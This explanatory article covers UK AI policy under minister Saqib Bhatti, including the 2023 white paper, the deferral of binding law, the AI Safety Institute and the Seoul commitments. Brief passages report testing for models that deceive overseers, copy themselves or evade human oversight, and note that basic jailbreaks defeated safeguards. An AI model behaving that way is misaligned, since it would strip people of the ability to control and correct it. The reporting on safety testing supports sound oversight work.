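# Saqib Bhatti on UK AI regulation and the AI Safety Institute

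## Bhatti's post and the policy he had to defend

Saqib Bhatti is a British Conservative politician who was the UK's junior minister for tech and the digital economy during the last eight months of Rishi Sunak's government. In the House of Commons he answered for a policy that left artificial intelligence (AI) to existing regulators, relied on voluntary agreements with the leading AI companies and put off binding law. He inherited this policy, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had published in March 2023, before he joined the department that November.

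### Career

Bhatti earned a law degree at the London School of Economics and became an accountant. In 2018 he became the youngest president of the Greater Birmingham Chambers of Commerce, and at the December 2019 general election he won the West Midlands seat of Meriden. In the following years, according to UK Parliament, he sat on two committees on technology bills, one on the security of connected products and one on parts of the Online Safety Bill that the government had sent back for further scrutiny. From September 2022 he was also the Conservative Party's vice chairman for business.

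Bhatti raised AI with the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, in 2023, as the government prepared to host an international AI safety summit that November. He asked what measures would foster the technology while protecting the public through appropriate regulation. In a comment on his website, he described meeting local firms every week that AI was transforming, chiefly in life sciences, car-making and tech. He wanted a "proportionate and reasoned approach" to the guardrails on its use. Sunak replied in similar terms, also speaking of guardrails and calling the government's approach "responsible and proportionate".

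The exchange is weak evidence of Bhatti's private opinion, even though it predates his ministerial brief. According to Saqib Bhatti MP, he was then a parliamentary private secretary, an unpaid aide to ministers, at the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, and MPs in that role are expected to support the government. The exchange does show that he was comfortable with the policy before he had any duty to explain it.

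Bhatti joined DSIT on 13 November 2023 in his first ministerial job and left on 5 July 2024, the day after the Conservatives lost the general election. He kept his seat, which boundary changes had turned into Meriden and Solihull East. In opposition he shadowed DSIT and health until November 2024, then spoke on culture, media and sport until July 2025, and has been a shadow education minister since. Ben Spencer has held the party's AI brief since September 2026. DSIT no longer exists. The government broke it up in 2026 and divided its work between two other departments and the Cabinet Office, according to the official page for the *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*.

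### The division of AI work in the department

Three DSIT ministers dealt with AI in Bhatti's time. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, had signed the foreword to the March 2023 policy. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI and intellectual property, sat in the House of Lords and could not answer MPs in the Commons, so Bhatti did. The government's description of his post, *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State (Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy)*, lists AI ninth of ten entries, after online safety, digital skills, semiconductors and digital identity, among others. The wording on AI is also narrower than for most of the rest. He was responsible for online safety "policy" and digital identity "policy", but on AI his task was "supporting the delivery" of the government's programme in the Commons, including the AI Safety Institute, the new state body for testing advanced AI models.

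So when Bhatti told MPs whether the government would legislate on AI, he was reporting a decision that was mainly for others to make. Collective responsibility also required him to support government policy in public or resign. Civil servants draft most written answers, and ministers approve them. His parliamentary statements are therefore good evidence of the government's position and the reasons it chose to give, but much weaker evidence of his own views. Remarks that went further than the official line required are better evidence of those views, as are his speeches after July 2024, although shadow ministers also speak for their party.

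Donelan represented the department at the main select committee hearings on AI. On 13 December 2023, a month after Bhatti's appointment, she appeared before MPs with Sarah Munby, the department's most senior civil servant. The transcript, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), is one of the fullest accounts of the policy from that winter. Donelan was also the ministerial witness on 6 February 2024 in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024). Bhatti sent the Lords Liaison Committee the department's response on democracy and digital technologies in *Letter from Saqib Bhatti MP* (2024), but most of what he said about AI as a minister comes from Commons debates and written answers.

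### The March 2023 white paper

Bhatti had to defend *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published on 29 March 2023. White papers set out British government policy, often ahead of a bill. This one proposed no general AI law or new AI regulator, and it set no legal definition of AI. It described the technology by two traits: adaptivity, meaning a system learns patterns its makers may not have intended or foreseen, and autonomy, meaning it can act without a person directing each step. Regulators could then define AI more precisely for their own fields.

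The core of the document was a set of five principles for regulators to apply:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their life, and someone should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and how an organisation uses an AI system and, to a degree that fits the risk, how it reaches its results.
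- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine people's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: there should be effective oversight of AI systems, with clear lines of responsibility for them.
- Contestability and redress: people should, where appropriate, have a way to challenge a harmful AI decision.

Each regulator was to decide what these principles meant in its own field and issue guidance, using powers it already had. The Financial Conduct Authority would do this for banks and insurers, for example, and the medicines regulator for diagnostic software. DSIT's reason was that the risk of an AI system depends on its use. A technique that recommends films may also help decide who gets a loan, and a regulator that knows lending is better placed to judge the second use. Donelan also argued against creating a single AI regulator, telling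 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it would duplicate the work of existing bodies and take a long time to set up.

At first the principles had no statutory force, so neither regulators nor companies broke the law by ignoring them. DSIT argued that rigid new requirements could hold back innovation and slow the government's response to changes in the technology. It wanted to watch the principles in use before deciding whether they needed legal backing. The position was the same ten months later, in February 2024, when the UK Government's *Implementing the UK’s AI regulatory principles* (2024), its first guidance to regulators, described the principles as voluntary and let each regulator decide how to consider them.

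Critics objected to the principles' vagueness as well as their legal weakness. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (2023), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, told the government that it was unclear how regulators should interpret the principles or weigh one against another. Its example was fairness, which might or might not include a commitment to keep bias out of AI systems or to make the workforce that builds them more diverse. The point about bias is a little harsh, since the white paper does name unfair discrimination. But the complaint about weighing is sound. A more transparent system can be easier to attack, and the white paper left each regulator to choose between transparency and security when they conflict, so two regulators could settle the same conflict in opposite ways and both be following the policy.

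### The duty held in reserve

DSIT planned for the possibility that voluntary principles would not be enough. After an initial period, and "when parliamentary time allows", it expected to introduce a law requiring regulators to "have due regard" to the principles. The phrase has a settled meaning in British law. The Equality Act 2010 places such a duty on public bodies, and courts have read it as an obligation to give a matter serious and conscious thought, but not to reach a particular result. Under the proposed duty, a regulator writing guidance on AI would have had to consider fairness, for example, but could still have concluded that other aims mattered more. The duty would have applied only to regulators and placed no new obligations on companies.

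The commitment was also conditional. The government would not pursue the duty if the framework worked without it, according to a summary by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy thought even the full commitment was too weak. It feared that without a plan to make regulators adopt and enforce the principles, any good they did would be lost.

By the time Bhatti took office, the duty had become an awkward subject for ministers. The King's Speech of November 2023, which set out the government's bills for the parliamentary session, included no AI bill. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Donelan how a single-clause bill obliging regulators to have due regard to the government's own principles could stifle innovation. She replied that regulators already had to obey existing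 legislation, and that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that one aspect of AI and leave out the others. She accepted that the government would eventually have to legislate. Donelan had given a reason for putting the clause into a larger bill later, but had not identified any harm that the clause would do by itself, which was what Clark had asked about.

### The central function

A system with many regulators can produce contradictory guidance or leave gaps, where an AI product falls between two regulators or the responsible one lacks the necessary powers. DSIT's remedy was a set of central functions inside government. Officials would monitor how the framework was working, assess risks that cut across sectors, look for new ones and help regulators apply the principles consistently. Mishcon de Reya considered these functions critical, because some regulators might lack the money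 and expertise to do the job and others might be too heavy-handed without clear guidance. The firm warned that the functions would need substantial investment and noted that the government might later hand them to an independent body.

Donelan told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in December 2023 that the central team already existed within DSIT and was growing. Its role was to support regulators, and it had no regulatory powers. Munby put the number of staff in dedicated AI teams at around 120, in a department of a little over 2,000. The government had also given £2 million to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which regulators with an interest in digital markets coordinate their work. Membership is voluntary, and many regulators whose fields are affected by AI do not belong. Bhatti had a small part in explaining these arrangements, telling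 Parliament in a written answer that appears on Saqib Bhatti MP that the department's Central AI Risk Function owned the government's register of AI risks.

It was harder to establish whether the team had found any gaps. Clark's committee had recommended a gap analysis, a review of each regulator's powers against the risks that AI might bring. Donelan said that the department had not done one "as formally" as that. She thought a single analysis would be out of date within months, so the work had to be continuous. Munby insisted that it was still systematic, since officials were asking every regulator about its capabilities and powers. She said some regulators had at first thought they needed new powers, then changed their minds as their expertise grew. That may well be right. But the department had published no analysis and would not commit to a date for one, so MPs could not check the claim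 that existing powers were broadly sufficient, on which the whole approach depends.

### How the policy would apply to a recruitment tool

Suppose a retailer buys software that scores job applications and rejects the lowest-scoring half before any manager sees them. The developer trained it on the retailer's past hiring decisions, and it has learned to mark down people with gaps in their employment. More women than men have such gaps because more women take time out to care for children.

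The first relevant law is the Equality Act 2010. A practice that applies to everyone but puts one sex at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, unless the employer can show it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. A rejected applicant could take the retailer to an employment tribunal. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the Act, could investigate.

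Data protection law, enforced by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also applies because the software processes personal information. The retailer would have to process the applications fairly and tell candidates how it was using their data. When Bhatti was a minister, the law also restricted significant decisions made by a machine with no human involvement. Where it allowed such decisions, the candidate could generally ask for a person to review them. (Parliament loosened the restriction in 2025 but kept similar safeguards.) If a recruitment agency ran the software instead of the retailer, the inspectorate that policed employment agencies in Bhatti's time would also have had an interest.

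Three of the five principles therefore have a fairly direct legal counterpart: fairness in both statutes, transparency in data protection law, and contestability in the tribunal claim and the request for human review. This kind of case supports the government's approach most strongly, and Munby used a similar one. She told the committee that companies already had data protection obligations around fairness and non-discrimination. She said they lacked an explanation of how to meet those obligations with more sophisticated technology, which the ICO could provide through guidance without new powers.

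The same example shows weaknesses in the approach. The rejected applicant could sue under the Equality Act but not for a breach of the fairness principle, which created no rights. She would first have to suspect that the software had treated women differently, which is hard when she cannot see other applicants' scores. Her discrimination claim would ordinarily be against the retailer, though the developer built the model and knows far more about how it works. No regulator was responsible for recruitment as a whole. An employer that hired directly answered to the equality and data protection bodies, which each cover the entire economy. Neither had a duty to examine such a tool before it went on sale.

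The European Union put its rules into one statute, the AI Act, which became law in 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, bans a few uses and sets legal requirements for high-risk systems, with fines for breaking them. Software that filters job applications counts as high-risk, and the Act makes its developer responsible for the quality of the training data, for technical documentation and for designing the system so that people can oversee it.

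## The case for delaying binding AI law

On 15 November 2023, eight days after the King's Speech, MPs asked Bhatti why the government had no AI bill. He had been in his post for two days. One MP reminded him that the white paper had promised legislation. Bhatti replied that the government was not ruling out a law, but had to understand the risks first and then adapt. Parallel Parliament's *Saqib Bhatti*, a page that collects his contributions in the Commons, includes the exchange.

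Two other MPs wanted action on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. One asked for binding rules and mentioned a faked recording of the Mayor of London, but Bhatti addressed only the fakes. The other said Rishi Sunak had warned that terrorists could use AI to build chemical or biological weapons, yet had failed to regulate while the United States and the European Union acted. Bhatti promised a "contextual and proportionate response" and said the Americans saw Britain as a global leader.

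His reason for waiting suits some laws better than others. Rules for the developers of frontier AI have to reflect what their models can do, and in late 2023 governments knew little about that. But the white paper had promised a much smaller measure, a duty on regulators to have due regard to its five principles. A regulator can consider fairness in lending without knowing whether a future model could help build a weapon. Bhatti did not separate the two kinds of law, so he treated uncertainty about frontier AI as a reason to postpone both.

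### The evidence on regulators' powers

The government also had to show that regulators could manage without a bill. On 8 November Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, had told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the ICO needed no additional powers. Greg Clark asked to see the assessment behind this. Mian pointed to guidance the ICO had published and said the department would return to the question. Clark thought it would be an extraordinary coincidence if AI had changed so fast and no regulator's powers needed adjustment. Mian replied that Parliament kept updating the law. It had just passed the Online Safety Act, and bills on digital markets and data protection were on their way. Clark thought this proved his point: some regulators were gaining powers because a suitable bill happened to be going through, and the rest had no such bill.

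An MP then asked DSIT in writing what evidence it had that regulators' powers were sufficient. Bhatti's answer of 29 November, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mostly lists what regulators were doing. The ICO had written guidance on AI and data protection, the medicines regulator had a plan for AI in medical devices, and the competition regulator had reviewed the market for foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products. None of this shows that regulators could make a developer comply.

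At the end of the answer, Bhatti said that officials were asking regulators how ready they were, and that DSIT might respond to "gaps that emerge" by extending a regulator's remit or adding powers. Mian had promised to keep the matter under review, but Bhatti went further by naming a remedy that would usually require legislation.

On 13 December Patrick Grady of the Scottish National Party (SNP) asked about AI bias against people with characteristics protected by the Equality Act, such as race, sex and disability. He cited research by the Institute for the Future of Work, which had found that audits of AI recruitment tools often failed to ensure compliance with equality law. Bhatti pointed to the fairness principle and the AI safety summit that Britain had hosted in November. When the SNP's spokesperson followed up, Bhatti gave a fuller answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers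 to Questions* (2023). He applied the white paper's argument about context to bias, saying that regulators should explain what fairness means in their own sectors, with guidance from DSIT. But Grady had described poor compliance with an existing law, and guidance mainly helps employers who are trying to comply.

Bhatti gave his first interview as a minister the same month. In UKTN's *‘Fabric of society’ hangs in balance of AI regulation, tech minister warns*, he said that getting regulation wrong could affect "the very fabric of our society", while getting it right would make Britain a pioneer. He denied that the country was behind the EU, which had just reached a provisional deal on its AI Act. He was confident of finding a solution for companies facing two sets of rules because Britain would be "leading the charge".

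Such high stakes are a reason to draft a law carefully, but also a reason not to go without one for long, and Bhatti did not weigh the risks of waiting. His answer about companies with customers in both markets also has a problem, because, as UKTN noted, many firms find it simpler to follow the stricter rules everywhere. A lighter British regime saves those firms little, so most of the benefit goes to companies that sell only in Britain.

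### The conditions for legislating

On 6 February 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its response to the white paper consultation, which had received 409 written replies. Most respondents agreed that a statutory duty would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates, and about a third wanted further targeted legislation. Others feared that a rushed duty would disrupt innovation. The department sided with them for the time being, but still expected to introduce the duty after a trial period.

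In the meantime, the government offered regulators £10 million to build their expertise and asked 14 of them to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. A steering committee of officials and regulators would coordinate the work from the spring. DSIT would also consult on its register of AI risks and check regulators' powers for gaps.

In its response, DSIT admitted that sector-led regulation fails in places because general-purpose models have too many uses to fit within any one regulator's remit. It said many regulators also struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that build these models. DSIT gave the example of a biased recruitment tool built on a foreign company's model, where equality law would generally hold only the employer liable.

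DSIT therefore sketched binding measures for the most capable models. They would apply to a small number of developers, identified by the computing power used in training and by tests of what a model can do. Possible duties covered risk management, corporate governance and transparency about training data. According to Sifted's *AI startups stay cool as UK signals ‘binding’ safety requirements* (2024), this was the first time the government had recognised that voluntary commitments might not be enough.

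DSIT would legislate only "once understanding of risk has matured". More specifically, it would have to conclude that:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and targeted measures could reduce the risks;
- it could not be confident that every relevant company would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- binding measures would reduce risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

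These are sensible conditions to check before passing a law, but nobody could use them to tell when to pass one. DSIT attached no date, capability score or number of incidents to them, and it made nobody responsible for reporting on them to Parliament. It listed when to intervene among the questions it had yet to answer. By DSIT's own account, the condition on legal powers was already close to being met in February 2024, since it had just explained how existing law could miss the risks of general-purpose models. The condition on innovation would let ministers delay legislation even if all the others were met.

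A government that waits for clear evidence of danger before deciding to legislate would also have to wait for Parliament to pass the law. Clark had warned in November that, after that King's Speech, the next chance to legislate might not come until 2025.

### The meeting of 26 February 2024

Bhatti presented the response to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI (APPG AI), an informal group of MPs and peers with outside advisers. The group calls its record, *Feedback on the Government Response to the White Paper Consultation* (2024), a "creative transcript". Its editors left out some of the discussion, and at one point Bhatti appears to call himself Secretary of State, a post he never held. It is therefore safer to paraphrase his remarks than to quote them, and where the record shows no reply from him, the editors may have cut it.

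Bhatti went through the funding for regulators, the April deadline, the steering committee and the risk register. He also said it was his personal mission to give AI's opportunities as much attention as its risks, and complained that he had once spent nine-tenths of an interview on opportunities, only for the headlines to be all about risk. He accepted that binding measures for the most capable models would come eventually.

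Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer who co-chaired the group, asked how standards for testing and auditing AI could take hold unless the government made them compulsory. He also doubted a voluntary system in which regulators had no real power to enforce. This slightly overstated the problem, because regulators can enforce existing law, and the ICO can fine a company for misusing personal data. But they could not enforce the five principles. Bhatti answered that the policy's emphasis on regulators would compel them to deliver. He said he was not against legislating, but that binding measures now would risk derailing Britain's progress in innovation.

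His case rested mainly on this claim, but he gave little evidence for it. He didn't say which rule would do the damage or what type of company would suffer. A compulsory standard for every business that uses AI could well be expensive, but DSIT's sketch covered only a few very large developers, and the startups Sifted wrote about seemed relaxed.

Zoe Webster, who ran AI at the telecoms company BT, thought that too little assurance was already holding innovation back. She said businesses nervous about the safety of AI were using it only internally. They had seen the parcel company DPD's chatbot swear and criticise the company, and Air Canada's give a customer answers that did not match the airline's policy. Suppliers pitching AI to BT struggled to answer basic questions about their own products. Webster wanted the government to make the Bletchley commitments mandatory soon. Leading AI companies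 had made these commitments around the November summit, and they included giving governments access to models for testing. She also wanted a duty to report incidents, so that companies could learn from each other's mistakes.

Bhatti replied that trust would grow as technical standards developed. He agreed that bias was a substantial risk and spoke at length about digital skills, but his printed answer does not mention making the commitments mandatory. Webster's proposal was awkward for his position. If the government had to understand the risks before legislating, a legal duty to report incidents was one way to learn about those risks.

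Yatin Mahandru, of the IT company Cognizant, asked whether publicly funded regulators could keep pace with companies able to outspend them. Bhatti had already told the meeting that the main digital regulators were ready for AI, and he did not mention their budgets in his printed reply. Divided equally, £10 million would have given the 14 regulators about £700,000 each. For comparison, Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the safety summit, had told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training its GPT-4 model.

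David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, suggested a middle option in which the government could set strict requirements for transparency and accountability inside companies without restricting technical work. Bhatti said he could not put some principles above others. His reply did not address Leslie's proposal for a binding rule designed to avoid the harm to innovation that worried Bhatti.

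Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, asked what a future regime for the most capable systems would contain. Bhatti referred him to the white paper response and declined to give a personal opinion. He warned that ministers would face a critical judgement if a model failed the government's safety requirements in testing, and that they would act if developers left the voluntary process.

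This was the closest he came in the meeting to naming a trigger for legislation. A major developer's withdrawal would be fairly easy to recognise and fits DSIT's condition about voluntary measures. A failed test would be much harder for outsiders to identify. The white paper response set no pass mark, and DSIT had written that the AI Safety Institute would not designate any system as safe, because the available techniques might not justify doing so.

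Bhatti also told the group that in his third week as a minister he had met several members of the European Parliament, including a rapporteur (a member who steers a bill through the Parliament) who had worked on the AI Act. The rapporteur told him that Britain had got its approach right, and Bhatti said he nearly fell off his chair. The story is very weak evidence. He did not name the rapporteur, so nobody can ask whether the compliment was about sector-led regulation or the safety summit, or was only meant politely. The European Parliament as a whole had certainly not changed its mind, since it passed the AI Act by a large majority the following month. Bhatti also cited support from Google DeepMind, but DeepMind was one of the companies that binding rules would have covered.

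### From the regulators' plans to a promised bill

The regulators published their plans around the April deadline. Most explained how the laws they already enforced applied to AI and set out the guidance they intended to write. This gave some support to Bhatti's case for delaying binding law, though the Equality and Human Rights Commission warned that limited resources would restrict its work.

The committee chaired by Clark, a Conservative, published its final report on AI governance on 28 May 2024, two days before Parliament dissolved for the general election. It accepted much of the government's approach, including the view that existing powers and voluntary commitments might be enough, but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if they were not. It called the £10 million clearly insufficient. It also found that the government lacked a usable test for when to change course,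 and asked ministers to set out the criteria that would trigger a decision to legislate and to report to Parliament on them every quarter.

Labour won the election on 4 July 2024 with a manifesto promise of binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month repeated the aim but named no bill. In November, Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, said legislation would come within a year. The Guardian reported that by June 2025 ministers had postponed it in favour of a wider bill that would also cover copyright.

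Bhatti's caution gained some support in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. However, the problems were mostly with broad rules for many uses of AI, while DSIT had outlined narrow rules for a few developers.

By late 2026 parliamentary committees had lost patience with the delay. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described British law on AI as patchy and confused, with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. It objected that powerful developers could pass liability on to the organisations using their systems, which was the problem in DSIT's recruitment example. The committee called for an AI bill, and its chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single AI regulator with enforcement powers,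 according to its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The government's reply on 20 November stressed the role of existing regulators, much as Bhatti had.

Two days earlier, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on frontier AI. They found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier models and that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to them before release. They identified ten gaps, including the lack of the mandatory incident reporting that Webster had asked for in February 2024.

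Andy Burnham, the Labour Prime Minister, answered questions from senior MPs on 30 November, and Byrne published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham read from a letter in which the government's AI testing institute warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, to keep humans in control of AI. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called AI that improves itself without human control a "dangerous tipping point". But when MPs asked about a British AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes to secure the compact at the G20 summit in November 2027, though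 he accepted that some safeguards might have to start sooner. The government has set no timetable for a bill.

Bhatti wanted to wait until the government understood the risks, whereas Burnham believes he understands them well enough to call for urgent action but is waiting for other countries. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models and are largely beyond the reach of British law, which gives him a practical reason to wait. But his plan also depends on governments that may not want strict rules. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that in September Donald Trump told the United Nations he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, hours before Burnham asked the same assembly for a single set of global standards. Trump has since spoken of guardrails himself.

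## The AI Safety Institute and the Seoul summit statement

International agreement was part of the government's AI policy before Bhatti became a minister. Rishi Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, less than two weeks before Bhatti's appointment. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which created no legal duties. They agreed that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible, and backed an international scientific report on the risks of frontier AI.

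At the summit, a smaller group of governments and the leading AI companies also agreed that states should help test the most advanced models before and after release, according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute to do this work in Britain. It was the permanent successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers had set up earlier that year, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

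### What the institute could and could not do

The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It would test advanced models, carry out safety research and pass information between governments, companies and academics. It would first test models for capabilities that could help someone make a weapon or launch a cyberattack, harms to society such as bias and manipulation, and weak safeguards. It would also check for signs that people might lose control of a model, such as an ability to deceive its overseers or copy itself.

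There was a good case for such a body because most tests of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, and outsiders could not verify the results. A government can also use classified knowledge about weapons that it could not safely give to a company.

But the institute was not a regulator. Companies shared information with it voluntarily, and it took no responsibility for release decisions. If its staff found that an unreleased model gave a novice useful help with a biological weapon, they could tell the developer and warn ministers, but they could not order the developer to fix the model or hold it back. They would only find the problem if the developer had given them access, and even then, as DSIT acknowledged, tests might miss some of what a model could do.

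In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were asking how long the AI Safety Institute's tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. According to The Verge Today's summary of the report, *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, no policy stopped a company from releasing a model found to be risky in testing.

### Bhatti's early answers

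The summit and the institute gave Bhatti some grounds for telling MPs on 15 November 2023 that the Americans saw Britain as a global leader. They gave Britain influence and expertise, but not the rules the MPs had asked for.

Luke Evans, a Conservative MP, asked Bhatti on 21 February 2024 about bringing more countries into the effort that had begun at Bletchley. Bhatti mentioned his conversations with G7 partners and said Donelan was meeting other governments, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024). He named no country that might join. All G7 members had signed at Bletchley, so talking to them would not by itself have added any countries.

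Saqib Bhatti gave more detail about the institute's work in written answers. One of those listed on his website concerns Inspect, free software that the institute released in May 2024 so that other researchers could run safety tests in a standard, repeatable way. An MP asked how DSIT would monitor Inspect's effect on global safety standards. According to the answer on Parallel Parliament, the institute would follow usage data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Such data can show how many people use a tool, but not whether it led any developer to make a model safer.

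In another answer, on 9 May, recorded by Parallel Parliament, Bhatti said the institute would study how advanced AI directly affects individuals and society, including democracy. This part of its work became less secure after he left office.

### The statement of 23 May 2024

Britain and South Korea hosted a second summit, in Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Donelan attended, and Bhatti reported the results to the Commons on 23 May, the day after Sunak called the general election. Streetguide's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the debate.

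Bhatti began with the institute, which had tested models before their release for the first time and published its first full results. It was also opening an office in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. He did not describe the results, although they bore on his argument for waiting until the government understood the risks. In April the institute had tested publicly available models and found that some could provide knowledge with both harmful and beneficial uses. The institute, now named the AI Security Institute, also reported that basic jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its restrictions) could defeat the safeguards.

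He also praised a "landmark agreement" with the United States. Donelan and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had signed a memorandum on 1 April. Under it, their countries' institutes would develop a shared approach to evaluating models, according to UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). This was probably the most useful of the partnerships Bhatti listed, since most of the leading developers are American.

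In Seoul, leaders agreed to link their national institutes in a network to share information about models and safety incidents. Bhatti called this "the Bletchley effect in action", and several governments had created institutes since Britain did. But the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists only ten countries and the EU as backers of the network, and China is not among them.

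Ministers from a larger group of countries agreed to work on shared risk thresholds. These would mark the point at which a model's capabilities could pose severe risks unless someone reduced them. Bhatti's examples were a model that could help someone acquire or use chemical or biological weapons and a model that could evade human oversight. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* shows that the governments had so far agreed only to develop proposals. They hoped to discuss the proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

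### What the companies had promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it would measure severe risks, which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would avoid them.

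Bhatti's prepared summary was accurate and closely followed a UK government press release. He said that "in the most extreme circumstances" a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The text quoted in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* also lets the company judge this itself, and it may go ahead if it assesses that the remaining risks would stay below the thresholds. The companies would set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate".

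He was less careful later in the debate. When the Conservative MP Mark Logan asked about keeping China involved, Bhatti replied that the companies had agreed in writing not to "deploy or develop models that test the thresholds". Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) has the same wording.

That would have been a much stricter promise. For example, a company's new model might give help with making a toxin that is dangerous enough to cross the company's own threshold. The company might then train the model to refuse such requests, add a filter and decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. The commitments would allow it to release the model, but Bhatti's version would not, because the model had already tested the threshold.

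Bhatti made two other mistakes in the same reply. He said the thresholds would come out of the Paris summit, but the companies were supposed to publish theirs before it. He may have been thinking of the thresholds governments were discussing. He also said companies from Britain had signed, but none of the 16 was British, unless he was counting Google because it owns the London-based DeepMind. These look like slips in an unscripted answer, not a change in policy. The earlier mistake matters most, because it made a voluntary promise sound like a ban.

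### Chris Bryant's questions

Chris Bryant, replying for Labour, said ChatGPT could have written the statement. He complained that the creative industries were absent from the summit and asked a long list of questions, including five about how much the government's agreements were worth.

He asked how governments would draw up the shared thresholds and what legal force these would have in Britain. Bhatti did not answer. The thresholds would have had no legal force without legislation, because British ministers cannot impose duties on companies by signing an international statement.

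Bryant asked whether companies were "still marking their own homework", and Bhatti partly answered by agreeing that the commitments were voluntary. He did not say who would check a company's assessment of its own model. The institute could check it only with the company's consent. Sunak later said in an interview that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

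Bhatti did not say whether the companies at Bletchley had shared their models with the institute before release, as Sunak had said they would. He also did not say whether China had signed the ministerial statement in Seoul. When Logan's question gave him another chance, he rightly said that it was "really important for China to be in the room", but did not address the signature. China had attended but not signed. The signatories were 27 other countries and the EU, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

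On the lack of legislation, Bhatti said the government would keep its regulator-led approach and would "not be afraid to legislate when the time is right". He did not say when that would be, or why Britain had taken no step comparable to President Biden's executive order on AI, which Bryant had raised. Kirsty Blackman of the SNP asked for a promise that AI regulation would not take as long as the Online Safety Act, but Bhatti did not give one.

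Bryant had just told Bhatti that Labour would make the most powerful AI companies report before training models above a capability threshold, test those models for safety and protect them with strong information security. Bhatti still accused Labour of being unable to say what it would legislate for. He could reasonably have asked where the threshold would be and who would enforce it, but he said there was "no robust detail" and moved on to recent investments in Britain.

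He used those investments to support his claim that safety is "an enabler of growth". The claim is plausible, since businesses may buy more AI if they trust it, but the investments don't prove it. A company may build a data centre in Britain because of customers, electricity or tax. The claim is also hard to reconcile with his warning in February that binding measures could derail innovation. If testing a model encourages growth, requiring a few large developers to allow testing needn't hold growth back. Bhatti did not explain why making testing compulsory would do harm.

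### Whether companies had shared their models

Greg Clark had asked Donelan much the same question about access on 17 April. Developers were about to release new models, and he asked whether the institute had seen them and whether companies had made the changes it requested. She replied that the institute was testing models before and after deployment, but declined to give specifics, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024).

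The evidence from that spring supports a modest version of Bhatti's claim. The Financial Times had reported in February that the institute had access to unreleased models such as Google's Gemini Ultra. In its progress report that May, the institute said it had seen real engagement from the leading companies. It mentioned testing "a frontier model" before deployment, in the singular, whereas Bhatti spoke of tests on "advanced AI systems".

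Politico had reported, as Computer Weekly noted, that the institute could not get access to some developers' models. OpenAI and Meta had reportedly not granted pre-release access to their models, and Anthropic had reportedly not yet allowed pre-release testing. Companies keep unreleased models secret, so the institute may have had access that neither side wanted to disclose. But if every company had kept its promise, ministers could have said so without naming any models.

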